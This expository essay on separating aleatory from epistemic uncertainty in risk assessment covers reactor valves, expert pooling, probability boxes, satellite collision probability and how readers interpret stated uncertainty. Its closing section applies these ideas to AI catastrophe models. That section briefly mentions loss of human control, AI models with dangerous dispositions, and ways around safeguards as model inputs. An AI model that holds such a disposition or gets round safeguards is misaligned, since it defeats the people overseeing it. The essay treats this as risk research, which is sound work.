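When an analyst averages expert judgments, the experts' independent errors tend to cancel, but their shared errors remain. For instance, nine engineers might estimate the pressure at which a containment building fails. Each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 30 kilopascals, and a computer program they all used adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 20. The total error in one engineer's estimate then has a standard deviation of √(30² + 20²), or about 36. For the average of all nine, it is √(30²/9 + 20²), or about 22, and adding more engineers who use the same program cannot bring it below 20.

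The engineers' disagreement reflects only their individual errors, so close estimates are not evidence that the program is right. A similar problem arose in Young's experiment, where the outputs of eight neural networks converged while the question remained unanswered.

The pooled forecast also depends on what the analyst averages. Suppose one expert is sure that a plant's yearly accident probability is 0.02, another is sure that it is 0.18, and the analyst trusts them equally. If she averages the two yearly probabilities and uses 0.10 for every year, she gets a 65% probability of an accident within ten years. If she averages the experts' ten-year forecasts, 18% and 86%, she gets 52%. Both methods give 0.10 for next year, but only the second preserves the disagreement about later years. The second is right if she thinks one of the experts has the plant's true yearly probability.

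### Redundant parts with the same unknown failure probability

Engineers often install two parts where one would do, so that a single failure causes no harm. Consider a system that fails only if two valves of the same type both fail to open. The analyst doesn't know the valves' failure probability *X*, but she has estimated it for both from the same records. If it is higher than she thinks for one valve, it is higher for the other. Given *X*, the valves fail independently, so both fail with probability *X*². The mean of this is

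E(*X*²) = E(*X*)² + Var(*X*)

An analyst who squares the mean failure probability leaves out the variance. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and engineers call the dependence that causes it the state-of-knowledge correlation.

*NUREG-1855, Revision 1*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, works through an example with their data. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.0015. Squaring that mean gives about 2.3 in a million for the probability that both valves fail, but this ignores the correlation between their failure probabilities. With the correlation included, the mean probability that both fail is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50.

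The effect is larger when the failure probability is more uncertain. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of *X* follows a bell curve, and describe its spread with an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. For an error factor of 10, the standard deviation σ of the logarithm is ln 10/1.645, or about 1.40. For any lognormal distribution,

E(*X*²)/E(*X*)² = e^(σ²)

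which here is about 7.1. If the mean failure probability is 1 in 1,000, the probability that both valves fail is therefore about 7 in a million, and squaring the mean gives only 1 in a million.

This factor of seven depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. Half of the joint failure probability comes from the highest 0.3% of the distribution, where a valve's failure probability is more than 19 times the mean. An analyst with a few hundred trials can't check whether the distribution has the right shape that far out.

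The correlation matters less if most of a plant's risk comes from other combinations of failures. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) estimates how much of the total risk can come from correlated parts before ignoring the correlation changes the total by 10%. The table lists those limits beside the lognormal formula.

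| Error factor | Joint failure probability of two parts, divided by the square of the mean | Limit for combinations of two correlated parts | Limit for combinations of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | about 18% | about 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 | about 8% | about 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 | about 2% | much less than 1% |

In a simulation, analysts can account for the correlation by drawing one failure probability on each pass and using it for every valve whose estimate comes from the same records. Before the simulation, they discard combinations of failures with very low frequencies because a large reactor model has so many combinations. NRC points out that if they calculate these frequencies without the correlation, they may discard some combinations they should have kept.

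Ignoring the dependence can either understate or overstate the risk. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen illustrated the influence of dependence with one example about a system and one about reliability over time. A simple calculation shows that the direction of the error depends on how the system fails. In a system of five parts, there might be even odds that every part has a failure probability of 0.02 or that every part has one of 0.18. If the system fails only when all five parts fail, treating them as independent understates its failure probability by a factor of about nine. If it fails when any part fails, treating them as independent gives a failure probability of 41% when the correct value is 36%. A plant's record over ten years resembles the second system, because a failure in any year counts as a failure over the whole period.

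Parts can also fail together because of a common event, such as a flood or a maintenance error. NRC treats these common-cause failures separately and warns that accounting for one kind of correlation does not account for the other. In an earthquake, the same shaking reaches every pump in the building, and similar pumps may also share an unknown weakness. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) developed a method to analyze this dependence in reactor equipment, focusing on the types where it matters.

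### The subjectivist's answer

A subjectivist can accept every calculation so far and still deny that there are two kinds of uncertainty. In her view, the calculations all involve dependence between events, which she can express with one joint distribution of beliefs that assigns a probability to every combination of events.

De Finetti's theorem lets her state odds on accident years without mentioning an unknown rate, and those odds also give the covariance an insurer needs. At the two-rate plant, the probability of accidents in both of two years is 0.0164, so the covariance is 0.0164 − 0.10² = 0.0064. For the two valves, she needs the probability that both fail, and she will get it wrong if she multiplies the two failure probabilities, because the failures aren't independent in her own beliefs.

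This answer also helps with a puzzle that Guarro discusses. A system fails if either of two components fails, and in ten tests one component failed once and the other never. An analyst who claims no prior knowledge of the components might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each component's failure probability. After the tests, she gets a mean failure probability of about 0.24 for the system. If she makes the same assumption about the system instead, she gets about 0.17. The results differ because her assumption about the components implies a mean of 0.75 for the system before any tests, while her assumption about the system implies 0.50, so she can't hold both. Guarro concludes that analysts must keep their distributions for components and systems consistent, which they do automatically if they use a single joint distribution.

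For a large problem, even a committed subjectivist needs a compact model such as the two-rate one, because 100 plants have about 10³⁰ possible patterns of accidents in one year.

Her strongest point is that the labels don't determine the dependence. In the weld experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Unwin and colleagues asked about one weld at a time. To find the probability that two welds at the same plant both crack, they would have had to decide whether the welds share a residual stress. Calling the stress epistemic wouldn't settle this, since two welds can each have a fixed but unknown stress unrelated to the other's.

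Guarro suggests a working criterion that comes closer to settling it. An epistemic quantity has an unknown value that stays essentially the same across the cases under study, while an aleatory quantity varies from case to case. Under this criterion, the label does indicate whether the cases share a value, but the analyst has to specify the cases. If each plant's rate depends on its own ground, the rate is epistemic for a study of one plant over many years and aleatory for a study of many plants in one year. The analyst could skip the label and state which plants and years have the same rate.

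Defenders of the distinction can reply that a joint distribution over accidents leaves out why the accidents are correlated. The shared design and the stormy weather give the same probabilities for next year's pattern of accidents across the 100 plants, but they call for different remedies. A company worried about the design should study it or build some plants to another design, while a company worried about storms should build in different regions. This is a good objection to a distribution that covers only accidents, but a subjectivist can meet it by also forming beliefs about the design and the weather, and about what would happen if the company changed either.

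The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the unknown rate represents. Someone who believes in objective chance says an accident raises the probability to 0.164 because the accident is evidence about the plant's real tendency to have accidents. A subjectivist says 0.164 follows from how the analyst's beliefs about the two years are connected. Both use the same probability for the next year, charge the same premium and install the same number of valves.

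## Whether ignorance needs a different mathematics from chance

The subjectivist and the believer in objective chance can agree on the number of valves because both describe ignorance of a failure rate with a probability distribution. Some risk analysts think this is a mistake. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argued that probability theory suits variability, but that analysts should use interval analysis for ignorance, which uses only upper and lower bounds. They objected that two-loop Monte Carlo often requires unjustified assumptions. The analyst must choose a probability distribution for every unknown fact before the outer loop can run.

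The French computer scientist Didier Dubois has long defended a similar view. In *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, Dubois and Guyonnet (2011) describe confusing aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as one of the most serious shortcomings in risk assessment.

### Intervals and probability boxes

An interval gives the lowest and highest values a quantity might have, but not which values in between are more likely. To add two intervals, the analyst adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together.

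A probability box, or p-box, combines an interval with variability. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a varying quantity is at most *x*. An analyst who can't determine *F* exactly gives two curves that enclose it:

*F*₁(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*₂(*x*) for every *x*

In a probability box, the slope of the curves reflects variability, and the gap between them reflects ignorance. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) summarizes the common ways of deriving these boxes from data or theory.

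For example, suppose the yearly highest water level at a plant follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the engineer knows only that its mean is between 3 and 4 meters. The probability that water tops a 5-meter wall next year is between 2.3% and 16%. If she spread her belief evenly over the possible means, she would get a single figure of 7.5%.

In larger models, Dubois and Guyonnet combine Monte Carlo simulation with intervals. The program draws the variable inputs at random, then finds the lowest and highest results possible as the remaining inputs vary within their intervals. After many draws, the lowest results form one edge of a p-box and the highest form the other. If an expert can also name a most plausible value within a range, Dubois and Guyonnet use a fuzzy interval, a set of nested ranges that the expert holds with different degrees of confidence.

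### The sum of two unknown quantities

Suppose an analyst knows only that two quantities, *A* and *B*, each lie between 0 and 1. Interval analysis gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum but assigns no probabilities within that range.

Many analysts would instead treat every value of *A* as equally likely, do the same for *B*, and assume that the two are independent. The distribution of the sum is then a triangle with its peak at 1. The sum has a 75% probability of being between 0.5 and 1.5 and only a 2% probability of being 1.8 or more, even though the analyst had no reason to think it was near the middle of its range.

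Scott Ferson used this example in an email exchange after a talk, *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020). He asked whether it was reasonable to assume independence just because the dependence is unknown. The table shows how much each assumption contributes.

| Assumptions about *A* and *B* | Probability that the sum is at least 1.8 |
|---|---|
| Each lies between 0 and 1 | 0 to 100% |
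| Each is also uniformly distributed | 0 to 20% |
| Both are uniform, and they are equal | 10% |
| Both are uniform and independent | 2% |

The effect grows with the number of quantities. If a hundred quantities are all uniform and independent, their sum has a 95% probability of being between about 44 and 56, while the interval is still 0 to 100. An analyst who knew almost nothing about each quantity is now nearly certain about their total.

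### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer that nobody has to make those assumptions. An analyst who suspects that the hundred quantities have a common cause could assign 50% probability to their being independent and 50% to their all being equal. Her probability that the total lies outside the range from 44 to 56 would then be about 47% instead of 5%, so the false precision came mostly from assuming independence.

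O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They were responding to "challenge problems" about expert knowledge from a 2002 workshop in Albuquerque, and they considered the problems unrepresentative of what experts can realistically provide. An engineer who gives a range for a valve's failure rate can usually say more, for instance that a value at the very top would surprise her. O'Hagan and Oakley accept that such statements are imprecise but measure the imprecision within a Bayesian analysis.

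This works less well when the expert can offer only a range. Aven and Zio (2010) concede in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* that a stated range does not justify a uniform distribution over it.

Terje Aven defends probability mainly by appealing to the purpose of a risk assessment. In *On the Need for Restricting the Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessments* (2010), he argues that critics who find probabilities too precise assume an assessment should objectively report the true risk. He thinks that if it should instead describe the analysts' uncertainty about unknown quantities, probability intervals often fail to support a decision.

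The operator with the $4 million safeguard has this problem if she knows only that her plant's accident probability is between 0.02 and 0.18. Her expected loss without the safeguard is between $2 million and $18 million, so she can't decide from the bounds alone whether to buy it. She could if it cost $1 million or $20 million. Aven and Zio describe a similar result for a reactor's standby liquid control system. Analysts who combined probabilities with fuzzy intervals could conclude only that the chance of the system's failure probability being 1% or less was between 21% and 61%. A decision maker who hired them for their expertise might reasonably ask for their own judgment of that chance.

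Bounds also require judgment. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) point out that an analyst who finds a single probability arbitrary may also find both bounds arbitrary. But they reject the view that probability is always sufficient, partly because the analyst and the decision maker are usually different people, and a politician may not want to adopt an engineer's beliefs. If experts agree on how an accident probability depends on an unknown quantity, and on that quantity's range but not its distribution, an interval for the accident probability expresses exactly what they agree on.

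In his reply to Aven, *Representation, propagation, and decision issues in risk analysis under incomplete probabilistic information*, Dubois calls the idea that an analysis using bounds is purely objective "misconceived" and recommends combining bounds with expert opinion. To reach a decision, Dubois and Guyonnet turn the bounds into a single number at the end, using a coefficient for the decision maker's optimism. If the operator takes a weighted average of her two possible losses, she should buy the safeguard whenever the higher loss gets more than one-eighth of the weight.

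This weight measures caution, much as ambiguity aversion does, and need not follow the rules of probability. A Bayesian may still call it a probability under another name, and it does have the same effect on this choice. But someone who knew only the ranges of *A* and *B* and weighted the bounds equally would assign 50% to a sum of at least 1.8, 50% to a sum of at most 0.2, and 50% to a sum in between, for a total of 150%. The advantage of Dubois and Guyonnet's method is that readers can see where the caution entered, whereas with a prior distribution it is harder to separate from the evidence.

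### False confidence

Ferson later helped develop an objection that applies even to carefully chosen priors. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) showed that whenever a probability distribution represents epistemic uncertainty, some false propositions are very likely to receive a high degree of belief. For example, whatever the true value of *A*, the proposition "*A* is more than 0.001 away from that value" is false, but the uniform distribution for *A* gives it a probability of at least 99.8%.

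Nobody would normally ask about that proposition, but satellite operators ask a similar question when two objects are about to pass each other. The objects collide if the distance between their centers is less than their combined radius, which is tiny compared with the error in a poor tracking estimate. Suppose the combined radius is 10 meters, the estimated miss distance is 50 meters, and the tracking error follows a bell curve in each of the two directions that matter.

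| Standard deviation of the tracking error | Probability of collision | Is a collision inside the 95% region around the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 0.0013% | No |
| 35 meters | 1.5% | Yes |
| 1,000 meters | 0.005% | Yes |

As the data get worse, the calculated probability of collision first rises and then falls, because the distribution eventually spreads over so large an area that little of it lies within 10 meters of a direct hit. Engineers call this probability dilution. Balch and colleagues report that a NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. In this example, once the standard deviation exceeds about 340 meters, no estimate could reach that threshold, even one that predicted a direct hit, so two satellites on a collision course would always appear safe.

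Balch and colleagues propose that a method should not be likely to assign a high degree of belief to a false proposition. Methods that meet this standard can't always make the belief that two satellites will collide and the belief that they will miss add up to 1, because poor data may support neither. They advise operators to draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite's estimated position and maneuver if the regions overlap, which caps the risk of collision at a level the operator chooses.

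Meeting the cap could require many unnecessary maneuvers. With a tracking error of 1,000 meters, an operator who maneuvered whenever the 95% region included a collision would have to do so at any estimated miss distance below about 2.5 kilometers. If the true miss distances are spread evenly over the area, she would make roughly 60,000 maneuvers for every collision she avoided.

If the even spread is accurate, 0.005% of passes with this estimate end in a collision, and the operator needs that figure to weigh a maneuver against the loss of a satellite. The 95% region instead limits how often she would fail to act when a collision was coming. The theorem shows that a low collision probability is not evidence of good tracking, but it doesn't show that the probability is wrong. A Bayesian operator with poor data could also calculate the value of better tracking before the satellites meet.

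### Whether the label can determine the method

Balch and colleagues hold that aleatory and epistemic probability share the same mathematics and differ only in subject matter. They classify the collision probability as epistemic because the satellites' paths are fixed and the estimates vary. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a probability may count as aleatory if the prior behind it was aleatory. An operator with good records of how closely thousands of satellites pass one another could then report the same 0.005% without objection.

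The choice of category matters more here than it did for an expected-utility maximizer. In the earlier models of the plant with the pump seal, moving facts between the categories left next year's accident probability at 0.10. But if the analyst must use intervals for whatever she represents as an unknown fact, her answer depends on which facts she represents that way.

| Unknown facts in the model | Accident probability with a distribution | Accident probability with intervals |
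|---|---|---|
| None, only the average probability | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The plant's rate | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| The plant's rate and next year's seal | 0.10 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Everything that determines whether an accident happens | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

Dubois and Guyonnet could object to the third row. They cite a principle that belief in an event should match its frequency when that frequency is available, and one new seal in five is defective. An analyst who follows this principle keeps the bounds at 0.02 and 0.18. But if industry records show that half of all plants have each rate, she returns to 0.10 under the same principle, although her own plant's rate is as fixed and unknown as before. The method then depends on whether she has relevant frequencies, and she still has to judge which plants are relevant.

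Anyone who wants the label to determine the method needs an objective way to assign the label, and the supporters of separate methods have not supplied one. In the first step of Dubois and Guyonnet's flowchart for choosing a method, the investigator decides whether to treat a quantity as constant. She may do so because it is constant, like the height of a chimney, or because she knows she will never get data on how it varies. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* calls aleatory uncertainty objective and epistemic uncertainty subjective, and lists typical methods for each, but finds that practical guidance on choosing a method remains limited. Li and colleagues base their recommendations for engineers on the type and extent of the information and the purpose of the analysis. These criteria are more useful than a label alone, but they leave the choice partly to the analyst.

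Some proposed rules are also hard to apply. Flage and colleagues discuss one, that analysts should use probability only when they have enough data. With a very large amount, analysts would know the failure rate and have no epistemic uncertainty left to represent. Someone would have to specify how much data is enough to justify a distribution but too little to settle the rate.

Ferson came close to giving up a strict rule in the 2020 exchange. He classified random noise in a sensor as epistemic, because it obscures a fixed value and averaging repeated readings reduces it, yet he accepted that a probability distribution can describe it. Edoardo Patelli offered the opposite case, the limited precision of a computer calculation, which he thought was irreducible and therefore aleatory but best represented by an interval. Ferson replied that a finer calculation would reduce it. He compared separating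 the two kinds of uncertainty to "dividing ice from snow" and wrote that in close cases the labels become "relative rather than absolute", but he still held that "epistemic uncertainty" generally refers to the kind that calls for an interval.

Bounds can be useful whether or not the uncertainty is labeled epistemic, because they show how much of an answer comes from assumptions. For example, suppose that extensive records put the failure probability of each of two valves at 0.0015. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both fail is about 2 in a million. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the failures are connected, that probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.0015, which is more than 600 times the figure for independent failures. More records of each valve alone would not narrow the range, but records of how often the two fail together would. Flage and colleagues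 recommend that analysts with poor knowledge still report exact probabilities, describe how strong the knowledge behind them is, and add intervals when the information comes in that form.

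## What separating the two does for communication

Flage and colleagues want analysts to describe the knowledge behind a probability because readers can't infer it from the number alone. Suppose two analysts each report a 10% probability of an accident at a plant next year. One has records of 100 accidents in 1,000 plant-years at similar plants, while the other has records of one accident in ten plant-years. The table is based on the assumption that the plant's yearly accident rate is fixed. A beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, represents ignorance of that rate.

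| | Records of 1,000 plant-years | Records of ten plant-years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an accident next year | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% range for the plant's yearly rate | 0.085 to 0.116 | 0.006 to 0.28 |
| At least one accident in ten years | 65% | 53% |
| Probability for the following year, after an accident next year | 0.101 | 0.18 |
| Probability that the rate is below 0.04 | almost zero | 31% |

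An operator who hears only "10%" can make a one-off decision about next year, since the mean is enough for that, but the range helps her ask better questions. The $4 million safeguard is worth buying if the accident probability is above 0.04, so she could ask the analyst with ten plant-years whether more data might change her decision and what they would cost. More records would hardly help the other analyst, so she could instead ask him how closely her plant resembles those in his records and what would make accidents rarer.

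### "Sure" and "chance"

People seem to draw a similar distinction in ordinary speech. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) begins with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan. Obama didn't know whether Osama bin Laden was there, and called it a "55/45 situation." He also worried that the raid might fail by chance, as some earlier presidents' operations had.

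Fox and Ülkümen reviewed an experiment by other researchers in which children aged four to six predicted the color of a block by placing trays under colored doors. Most children put a tray under each of the two doors when the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, but chose a single door when the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. The children knew the same amount about the color in both cases.

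In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) ran six studies comparing phrases like "I am 80% sure" with phrases like "I think there is an 80% chance". In 965 statements selected from the *New York Times* from 2008 and 2009, speakers used words such as "chance" and "likely" in 71% of statements about future events, but in only 45% of those about past events. Speakers also used these words more often for events they couldn't control.

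Listeners notice the difference too. In another study, 128 students read pairs of statements. In one pair, Colin is "70% sure" he will win a poker tournament, and Shane thinks there is a "70% chance" that he will. The students judged which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The 105 students in the main analysis gave the predicted answer on an average of 7.8 out of ten items, compared with the five expected from guessing.

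The wording of a question can also affect which evidence people use. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to estimate the probability that a friend had worn a cap to a lecture. The students read how clear their own impression of the cap was and how often the friend wore one. Those who filled in "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who filled in "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to the habit. An engineer may therefore draw on different evidence when an analyst asks how sure she is that a valve will work than when he asks for the chance that it will.

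However, these phrases only weakly indicate which kind of uncertainty a speaker means. In a study of 154 students, the share who preferred "sure" rose by only about 3 percentage points with each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable an event seemed. They also preferred "sure" in 62% of cases when they thought an event more likely than not, but in only 32% of other cases. "I'm 90% sure" may therefore mean little more than that the speaker expects the event to happen. Analysts should state explicitly which kind of uncertainty they mean.

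### More extreme judgments about knowable questions

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when a question seems knowable. They asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. Fans who read only that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on March 21 gave the Bulls, on average, a 72% probability of winning. Those who read that the teams would meet on three dates, including March 21, gave the Bulls 63% for the same game.

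The pattern also appeared across topics when about 200 people answered questions on 12 of them, from the sizes of oceans to soccer matches. The more knowable a topic seemed, the more extreme the answers were, with a correlation of 0.91 between the topics' averages. But topics also differ in how predictable they really are, so this correlation does not show that seeing a topic as knowable caused the extreme answers.

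A further experiment tested for a causal effect by having one hundred students guess a sequence of Xs and Os, after reading either that it followed a pattern or that it was random. They then estimated which of two cities would be warmer on July 1. The students who had looked for a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 percentage points further from 50% than the others did. The evidence is fairly weak because the difference was less than two standard errors and the instructions did not clearly change how knowable the weather seemed.

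Tannenbaum and colleagues found that more extreme judgments tended to be more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones, with no reliable difference overall. People who saw events as more knowable were better at distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't, but their percentages were further from the actual frequencies.

If readers of risk assessments react the same way, calling an uncertainty "epistemic" could push their own estimates toward 0 or 1. This is conjecture, because the participants judged things like sports and weather rather than reading risk assessments.

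None of these findings is evidence that the world contains two kinds of uncertainty. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe their distinction as "psychological rather than ontological", and the Bulls' game was equally predictable whichever question the fans read. In a conference talk, *Cognitive biases arise in conflating epistemic and aleatory uncertainty*, Ferson (2019) argued that the brain processes chance and ambiguity in different regions, but even if true, this would be a fact about people rather than about valves or earthquakes.

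Psychological research offers a practical reason to ask experts about the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* reports three experiments in which people gave distributions for quantities that involved both chance and ignorance. Their distributions were about as wide as chance variation alone would make them. People knew they were also unsure of things like the distribution's location, but did not widen their answers to account for this. An analyst could ask an expert how much pump lifetimes vary and how far off the expert's estimate of the average might be, then combine the two answers herself.

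### Stated uncertainty and trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will trust them less. Earlier research gives some support for this fear. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes surveys about environmental health risks. In one, most people took a discussion of ranges as a sign that the government was honest. In a similar follow-up, about a third thought such a discussion made the government seem less competent.

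*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. For example, some read only that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also read a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

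The sentence reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and slightly reduced trust in the report's writers. The range had no statistically significant effect on either. In a second experiment, the sentence again reduced trust in the number, but not in the writers.

The second experiment also included unemployment ranges half as wide and twice as wide. The width had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, though even the widest range extended only about 10% on either side of the estimate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a range will show readers how little the experts know. But readers might well notice the difference between 0.085 to 0.116 and 0.006 to 0.28, especially if the analyst explained what a typical range looks like.

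In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A vague statement that the number was uncertain could reduce trust in both. Kerr and colleagues recommend giving a numerical range where possible, though they cite another study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists.

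These results should reassure official bodies such as the European Food Safety Authority, which, as van der Bles and colleagues note, has committed to communicating the uncertainties in its evidence. But the experiments tested the effect of stating uncertainty at all, not of displaying aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separately. The closest comparison is a second study by Kerr and colleagues, in which 2,309 people in the UK read estimates of either current or projected COVID-19 deaths. Numerical ranges had little effect on trust in either case. A projection, however, combines chance with ignorance about the disease, so the study can't show how readers would react to separate displays.

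### When readers mistake sensitivity for confidence

Separate displays can also mislead. The usual display is a graph with one curve for each outer draw of a two-loop simulation, plus upper and lower bounds. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that readers may mistake these bounds for confidence limits on a probability, even though the bounds depend on how the analyst labeled the inputs as aleatory or epistemic.

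Its example is a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through the wall. The time to a leak is therefore

*T*(leak) = *T*(start) + *W*/*R*

where *W* is the thickness of the wall and *R* is the speed at which the crack grows. Both the starting time and the speed vary randomly. The Waterloo researchers ran the model with 100 outer and 100 inner draws, first with the starting time in the outer loop and then with the speed there. The mean probability of a leak was the same both times, but the bounds were very different.

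The reason is easier to see in a simpler version, where a crack starts after either 10 or 50 years and then takes either 5 or 15 years to grow through the pipe wall, with even odds in each case. The probability of a leak within 40 years is 50%, because the pipe leaks by then if and only if the crack starts at year 10.

| Input in the outer loop | Leak probabilities from the outer draws | Mean |
|---|---|---|
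| Starting time | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| Growth speed | always 50% | 50% |

Both rows come from the same model with the same inputs. But a reader who mistook these results for confidence limits would conclude from the first row that the experts know nothing about the leak probability, and from the second that they know it exactly.

According to the University of Waterloo page, the probability of a leak is a fixed number when the inputs' distributions are known. The bounds then measure how sensitive the result is to whichever input is in the outer loop. The probability is uncertain only if the analyst is unsure of something like the average starting time, or has run too few simulations. Two loops are appropriate if the outer loop contains only such uncertain parameters. But many programs, including one from the xLPR project on pipe fracture, let users label inputs as either aleatory or epistemic.

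This is a good argument when the question is about pipes in general. For one existing pipe, a crack may already have started, and an inspector might be able to find it. The first row then shows how far the forecast would move if she learned when the crack started, which is useful for deciding whether to inspect. The row is still not a confidence interval for the failure rate of such pipes. The graph needs a caption that identifies the inputs in the outer loop and explains why they are there.

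### One mean hazard for each expert

Because fractiles depend on the choice of model, the National Research Council's panel suggested showing decision makers each expert's mean hazard instead. Each mean includes all of that expert's uncertainty, so it does not depend on which parts the expert calls aleatory. A decision maker can then see how the decision would differ depending on which expert made it.

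The panel also thought this display would take less work, because analysts need less information to estimate a mean than a complete distribution and don't have to label every component of the uncertainty. The rival models would stay in the documentation for technical readers, such as regulatory reviewers. The panel still considered a full analysis of epistemic uncertainty very useful while experts are comparing and combining their models. It thought limited sensitivity analyses might be enough for deciding what to study next.

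The proposal has a drawback. At the site with the suspected fault, the panel's display would show 0.001 both for an expert who assumes random earthquakes and for one who sees a 10% chance of an active fault. That figure is enough for a decision about next year, but it doesn't show that digging a trench could change the second expert's figure to 0.01 or zero. The experts' means could also agree closely because the experts share an error.

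The analyst could fix the first problem by listing, beside each expert's mean, the feasible studies that might change it and by how much. The decision maker would then not have to interpret a set of fractiles to know what she could learn.

### What a report has to state

However analysts display the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, readers can interpret it correctly only if they know the question, the model, which data the analysts consider obtainable, and what different exposures have in common.

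For example, the analyst with records of ten plant-years gave a range of 0.006 to 0.28. She should explain that this range is for the plant's yearly accident rate, and that her probability of an accident next year is a single number, 0.10. She should also say that her model assumes a constant rate, since an aging plant might do worse than its record. If she had treated next year's pump seal as another unknown fact, the range of possible accident probabilities could have been wider with the same mean.

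Calling her uncertainty about the rate "reducible" is informative only if she specifies which data would reduce it. On average, ten more years of records from the plant would remove about half of the variance in her distribution for the rate. If the regulator must decide this month, those records will come too late.

Readers also need to know which exposures share an unknown, because they can't work it out from a range. In the valve example from NUREG-1855, a reader who wrongly assumed independence would understate the probability that both valves fail.

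How fast the analyst can learn her plant's rate also depends on whether other plants share it. Suppose her plant is one of 100 that a company owns. If they all have the same unknown rate, one year of records from all of them would remove about 91% of the variance in her distribution for it. If each plant has its own unrelated rate, she could learn nothing about hers from the other 99 plants' records, and the year would remove only about 9%.

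## Classifying the inputs of AI catastrophe models

Analysts who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe borrow the methods of reactor analysts, but they have no records from 100 similar plants, so they take many of their numbers from expert judgment. This makes it even more important for readers to know what each number refers to.

Some of these analysts study misuse, meaning harm that people cause with the help of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide misuse into scenarios, such as criminal groups that break into small companies and demand a ransom. For each scenario, their model in effect calculates

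expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They first estimate these inputs for a world without AI, then ask experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms, including loss of human control over AI systems. It uses broad bands for likelihood and severity because historical data are scarce or missing. A model of lost control also needs inputs for whether an AI system has a dangerous disposition and whether safeguards would stop it.

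### Four questions for each input

Readers can't tell how to use an input just from the label "aleatory" or "epistemic". They also need answers to four questions:

1. Which exposure does the input describe?
2. What do different exposures share?
3. Which data could someone get before the decision?
4. Which output of the model depends on the label?

The table gives short answers to the first three for six common inputs.

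| Input | Exposure | What exposures may share | Data available before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts per year | One year of activity by one type of attacker | The number of active groups and the tools they have | Logs of recent attacks |
| Success per attempt | One attempt on one type of target | Attackers' skill, flaws in widely used software | Incident records, trial attacks on the defenses |
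| Uplift from AI | One task, or one whole attack, with a given AI model | The AI model | A trial with that AI model |
| Dangerous disposition | One model family | Whatever the copies learned in training | Safety tests, a small first release |
| Failure of safeguards | One attempt to get past them | The safeguards' design, published ways around them | Attacks by hired testers |
| Severity | One successful attack or accident | Suppliers that many victims depend on | Records of past losses |

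The answer to the fourth question is much the same for all six. As with seismic hazard, relabeling alone changes the percentiles but not the expected damage or the probability of a disaster.

Readers also need to know which kind of uncertainty a published curve includes. In each run, Murray and colleagues' simulation draws a value for every input from the experts' distributions and calculates the expected damage. It does not simulate individual attacks, so the spread in the results comes entirely from epistemic uncertainty.

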